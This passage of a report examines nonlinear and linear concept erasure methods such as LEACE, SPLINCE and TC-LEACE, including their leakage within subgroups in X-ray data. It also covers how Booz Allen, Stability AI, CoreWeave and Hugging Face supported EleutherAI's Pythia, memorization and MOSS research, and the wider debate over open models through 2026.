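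Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to produce a code that is independent of gender and another to rebuild the original representation from the code plus the gender label. If the code is fully independent of gender and the reconstruction is perfect, the code must contain everything in the representation except gender. On the BERT biographies, with gender accuracy near chance at about 56%, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for the two versions of Obliviator. But training is not guaranteed to meet these conditions, and the theory assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false for real biographies because profession and gender are related.

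The proof also doesn't establish how a model will behave after erasure. Researchers often infer a concept's importance from how much the model's behavior changes. For example, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model predictions, uses LEACE to estimate how much a symptom influences a predicted disease. A large change may come partly from unintended damage to the model, as in the Pythia test. Unchanged performance is also ambiguous, because the model may have a redundant copy of the information or another way to compute the answer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Belrose and colleagues called for tests that erase much narrower concepts than part of speech and measure behavior directly.

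### Keeping the useful information

LEACE makes the smallest edit, but that edit may still remove information a task needs. If most of the professors in a dataset are men, deleting gender also deletes some of the information about who is a professor. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the covariance between the representation and the task label to stay exactly the same. Ravfogel also worked on LEACE.

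They proved that this often makes no difference. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE all delete the same directions and differ only in how they adjust the rest of the representation. A linear classifier refitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights) can compensate for the adjustment, so it makes identical predictions after any of the three. LEACE makes the smallest change, but that is no advantage in this setting. The size of the change can matter when the classifier is regularized or when the later parts of the model stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model.

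For that case, they tested how Llama models continue prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" with "he" or "she". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for plumber and low for nurse, and a factual score, which is high for waiter and low for waitress. In the unedited Llama 2 7B, each extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. That multiplier fell to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLINCE; a multiplier of 1 would mean no influence. For the factual score, the multiplier was 15.71 before editing, 12.14 with LEACE and 24.27 with SPLINCE.

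SPLINCE thus removed the stereotype without losing the factual information, but it made the model more sensitive to factual gender, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't keep the model's behavior the same. In Llama 3 8B, however, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead separate the concept from the task before applying an existing erasure method. This raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage of the concept.

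### Information within subgroups

He and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which also applies to SPLINCE. A hospital might share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. In their dataset of 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

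A linear score that detects collapsed lungs will be higher on average for patients with tubes, because more of them have the condition, even if the score carries no other information about tubes. LEACE removes that difference in averages. Any useful linear score must then offset it by differing between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis, which leaks information about tubes. He and colleagues proved that when the task and the concept are associated, no eraser can equalize the means both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the task.

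Their alternative, TC-LEACE, uses the same formula but equalizes the means within each diagnosis. People can still use the diagnosis, which they are allowed to know, to infer whether a tube is present. The table gives AUROC on new images.

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear detection of collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detection of tube within a diagnosis, strongest attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
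| Detection of tube within a diagnosis, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, a linear classifier tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5 for tubes, so a standard check would have found no leak. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still score 0.771. TC-LEACE cut the loss in linear task performance from 0.176 to 0.042 but leaked about as much, so neither method adequately protects medical records.

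The X-ray result comes from a single pair of attributes, and few of the images show a tube without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs on the celebrity faces, and LEACE left attackers with 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance within subgroups. TC-LEACE preserved more task performance mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, and its benefit across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All of these experiments used image models. The theorem applies equally to text, but the amount of leakage within subgroups would have to be measured separately for language models.

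## What companies contributed and what the research depended on

Companies supported the joint papers mainly with staff time and the computing power to train or run models. Booz Allen employed Raff and Biderman, Stability AI and CoreWeave provided processors, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, hosted the results. No known contract or payment record shows that Booz Allen also gave EleutherAI money.

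| Support | Provider | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Booz Allen | Raff's and Biderman's research |
| Compute | Stability AI | Training Pythia, the memorization study |
| Compute | CoreWeave | Some Pythia evaluations, concept scrubbing with LEACE |
| Free use of GPT-J | EleutherAI | The MOSS study |
| Hosting | Hugging Face | Pythia's models and checkpoints, data from the memorization study |
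| Money | Two public research funders, Bloomberg | Individual co-authors |

### Working time

Booz Allen's documented contribution is its employees' time, including some working hours that Biderman spent on EleutherAI work. According to the Pythia paper's list of author contributions, Raff "advised on the project and wrote the paper", a writing credit he shares with several others. Biderman led the writing, and Hailey Schoelkopf, of EleutherAI and Yale University, trained the models.

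EleutherAI was short of reliable working time. In *EleutherAI*, an account of how the group worked, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report that participants were unpaid and that some lost interest, delivered late or never delivered. An employer can solve much of this problem by letting a researcher do such work on salary. Stability AI may have done the same for Shivanshu Purohit, who optimized Pythia's code, helped run EleutherAI and listed both organisations on the Pythia and memorization papers.

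### Compute

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, provided the compute to train Pythia. Training all eight model sizes once took 136,070 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. More than half of that went to the 12-billion-parameter model, which trained on 256 processors for about 12 days.

The team trained the suite four times, running both the original and the corrected version on each of two datasets. Biderman and colleagues put the total at 544,280 processor-hours, or 62 years on a single processor. This is probably an underestimate, because they multiplied one figure by four even though the first round ran on slower software.

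Their estimate of about $10 million for 25 repetitions comes to $400,000 each. At that rate, the compute from Stability AI was worth roughly $1.6 million if a repetition means eight models, or $800,000 if it means all 16. Half of that compute was used to train the corrected version, which left the findings unchanged. A team with a fixed budget might well have kept the flawed version.

Stability AI also provided the compute for the memorization study, but the supply was limited. Running text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing every token at seven checkpoints would have taken more than twice as much as the original training. Biderman and colleagues instead tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, so their results don't cover the other 97% of the text.

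For the MOSS study, Booz Allen researchers Biderman and Raff used a free EleutherAI website that had already handled more than 3 million requests to GPT-J. To limit costs, the site returned at most 128 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to send unfinished programs back for the model to continue.

### Hosting

Pythia has 16 models with 154 saved checkpoints each, or 2,464 checkpoints in total. At two bytes per parameter, they take up about 15 terabytes, which would be expensive for a small non-profit to offer for download. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and redistribute them, so another site could host them in place of Hugging Face if somebody had kept a full set.

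The training data, the Pile, is more vulnerable to removal because it includes Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that an anti-piracy group forced offline in August 2023.

### Money

The papers acknowledge financial support only for individuals. The Dutch Research Council and a British doctoral training centre supported two Pythia authors, and Bloomberg gave a doctoral fellowship to one LEACE author.

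The only hint of a transaction between Booz Allen and EleutherAI comes from LittleSis, a database of connections between people and organisations. Its EleutherAI page lists Booz Allen under "Services & Transactions" but gives no amount, date or supporting document. The entry may reflect only Biderman's job.

Other evidence points weakly against a payment. Siviq's page *Booz Allen Hamilton*, compiled from tax returns, lists three non-profits that reported paying the firm, and EleutherAI is not among them. But such returns list only the highest-paid contractors, and the page doesn't cover payments by Booz Allen. Phang and colleagues, who include Biderman, thank CoreWeave, Google's TPU Research Cloud, Stability AI, The Eye, Lambda Labs and the investor Nat Friedman for supporting EleutherAI, but not Booz Allen. The firm's publicity about Biderman doesn't mention a donation either, although companies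 usually advertise their gifts. A later gift could still have gone unnoticed, because the public versions of American charities' tax returns generally omit donors' names.

EleutherAI's own budget was small. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, an entry in a commercial directory, lists annual revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, but doesn't give the year. If the revenue figure is right, the compute for Pythia was worth between 29% and 57% of a year's revenue.

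### The case for open research

In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Biderman argued that the government should provide much more compute for open research. EleutherAI and two foreign partners, Mila and LAION, held the only major grant for AI research on the government's largest supercomputer, and she considered this far too little. She asked for more funding for the Department of Energy's AI research and the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers access to compute.

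Part of her evidence was a comparison with other countries. Of the five largest publicly released language models, only the smallest came from the United States. No American academic institution had trained a model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

She also described research lost because companies kept models private. Google developed Minerva, a language model for mathematics, in 2022, but mathematicians couldn't use it. Academics helped Google build a second system, Baldur, on top of Minerva and lost access when the project ended.

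Her most emphatic request was for legal clarity about copyright and training data. She said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to disclose more but feared the legal risk. If so, public compute alone won't produce many fully open models, because the groups that use it will face the same risk when they publish their data.

EleutherAI stood to gain from the funding that Biderman requested, and some of her claims were too strong. She said that questions about reliability and transparency are "very easy to answer" with open models. But Pythia's mistaken conclusion about training order went uncorrected for two years even though all the data was public, and predicting memorization is still difficult. She also said that companies censor research into their models' limitations and suspend the accounts of people who try it. She linked to a Reuters report about Google's oversight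 of its own researchers, which is not evidence about suspended accounts.

Phang and colleagues argue for doing research in public as well as releasing models and data. EleutherAI did most of its work on a public Discord server, where anyone could follow a project and join in. Phang and colleagues believe that working this way exposes errors, spreads negative results that would otherwise go unpublished, and lets people without academic backgrounds become researchers. It also lets others take ideas without giving credit, a drawback they accept.

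The joint papers partly support them. Outside readers found errors in drafts of the memorization study. But public discussion didn't reveal the mistake about training order or the mislabelled 2.8B model, which other researchers found in 2025 using the released models and data.

### Raff on reproducibility

Raff has worked on a related problem for years. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he tried to implement 255 published papers without looking at their authors' code, to learn whether a reader could reproduce a result from the paper itself. He succeeded with 63.5% of them.

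In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022), Raff and Drew Farris argued that conferences put too much weight on whether authors submit code and shouldn't require it. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2025), by Raff and colleagues, divides reproducibility research into eight areas because people use the word to mean different things.

By that standard, Pythia's openness solves only part of the problem. Anyone with enough compute can rerun the training, but that can't show whether a finding holds for other models. According to the memorization study, no other set of models was suitable for repeating its work at the time. None of the joint papers gives Raff's interest in reproducibility as his reason for taking part.

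### Objections to company support

Baldur shows what can happen when researchers depend on a company for access. The joint papers largely avoided this risk because the sponsors provided compute and EleutherAI then published the models under a licence that can't be revoked. Researchers were still using Pythia in 2026, but a new project of that size would need a new sponsor.

Sponsors may also influence what researchers study. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that influential papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and rarely discussed possible harms. The Pythia team cited this paper as their reason for documenting their design choices and values.

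There is no sign that a sponsor chose the topics of the joint papers or altered the results. According to Booz Allen, Biderman proposed language models as a topic to her managers. The memorization study's main result was negative and didn't make anyone's product look better. But Stability AI was close to EleutherAI. Purohit was affiliated with both, and LittleSis lists Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, among EleutherAI's leadership, without giving his role. It's also impossible to tell from published papers which topics the researchers avoided.

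Booz Allen's work for defence and intelligence agencies raises a further concern. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker compared technology companies' influence over AI research to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. A security purpose is plausible for the malware papers, one of which lists the Laboratory for Physical Sciences, a research centre that works with the National Security Agency. Such a purpose is hard to see in a study of Java homework or a public set of small models. Booz Allen benefited from having experts on language models to offer its government clients, but anyone else could use the same models and results.

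The objection about misuse applies to open models whoever pays for them. Phang and colleagues concede that a group working in public can't vet every discussion for dangerous information, and the MOSS study shows how a student could misuse GPT-J. Biderman's reply to the general objection was that closed models are no safer, because users can easily get around their safety filters. That is a fair criticism of the filters, but a company with a closed model can still block a user or correct its service, while nobody can recall published weights.

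Releasing Pythia added little risk because models of similar size and ability, such as Meta's OPT, were already public. For stronger models, a better answer is to filter the training data. In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that removing selected topics from the data made a model less able to provide harmful information while preserving its general performance.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

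EleutherAI has continued to release data and models, including two models trained on the Common Pile in 2025. Its recent funding is harder to trace. Stability AI, Hugging Face and the design company Canva backed the non-profit when it incorporated in 2023, and LittleSis lists the foundation Open Philanthropy as a donor, but without a date.

Many other organisations now release models, but weights alone would support only some of the joint research. The table shows what each experiment required.

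| Experiment | Weights | Training data | Data order | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS study | No | Yes | No | No |
| Retraining Pythia with changed pronouns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting memorization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concept scrubbing with LEACE | Yes | No | No | No |

The researchers ran the concept-scrubbing experiments on Meta's LLaMA, using an independent imitation of its training data. Other models with open weights could serve the same purpose. Memorization research needs more than open weights. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues had to rule out Cerebras-GPT, a family of models from a chip company, because it lacked partly trained checkpoints, even though its training data was public.

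The closest successor to Pythia is probably Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, compared with Pythia's 12 billion. The institute has the kind of government support that Biderman wanted. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for its work on open models, about half from each.

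Nvidia may soon also own Hugging Face, the site that hosts Pythia. News of the deal emerged in August 2026, and Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, reported Nvidia's announcement on 3 September. Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's processors. The promise doesn't cover storage prices or free hosting, which matter more for thousands of old checkpoints that bring in no revenue.

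Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could use the site to control the distribution of AI models or harm its rivals.
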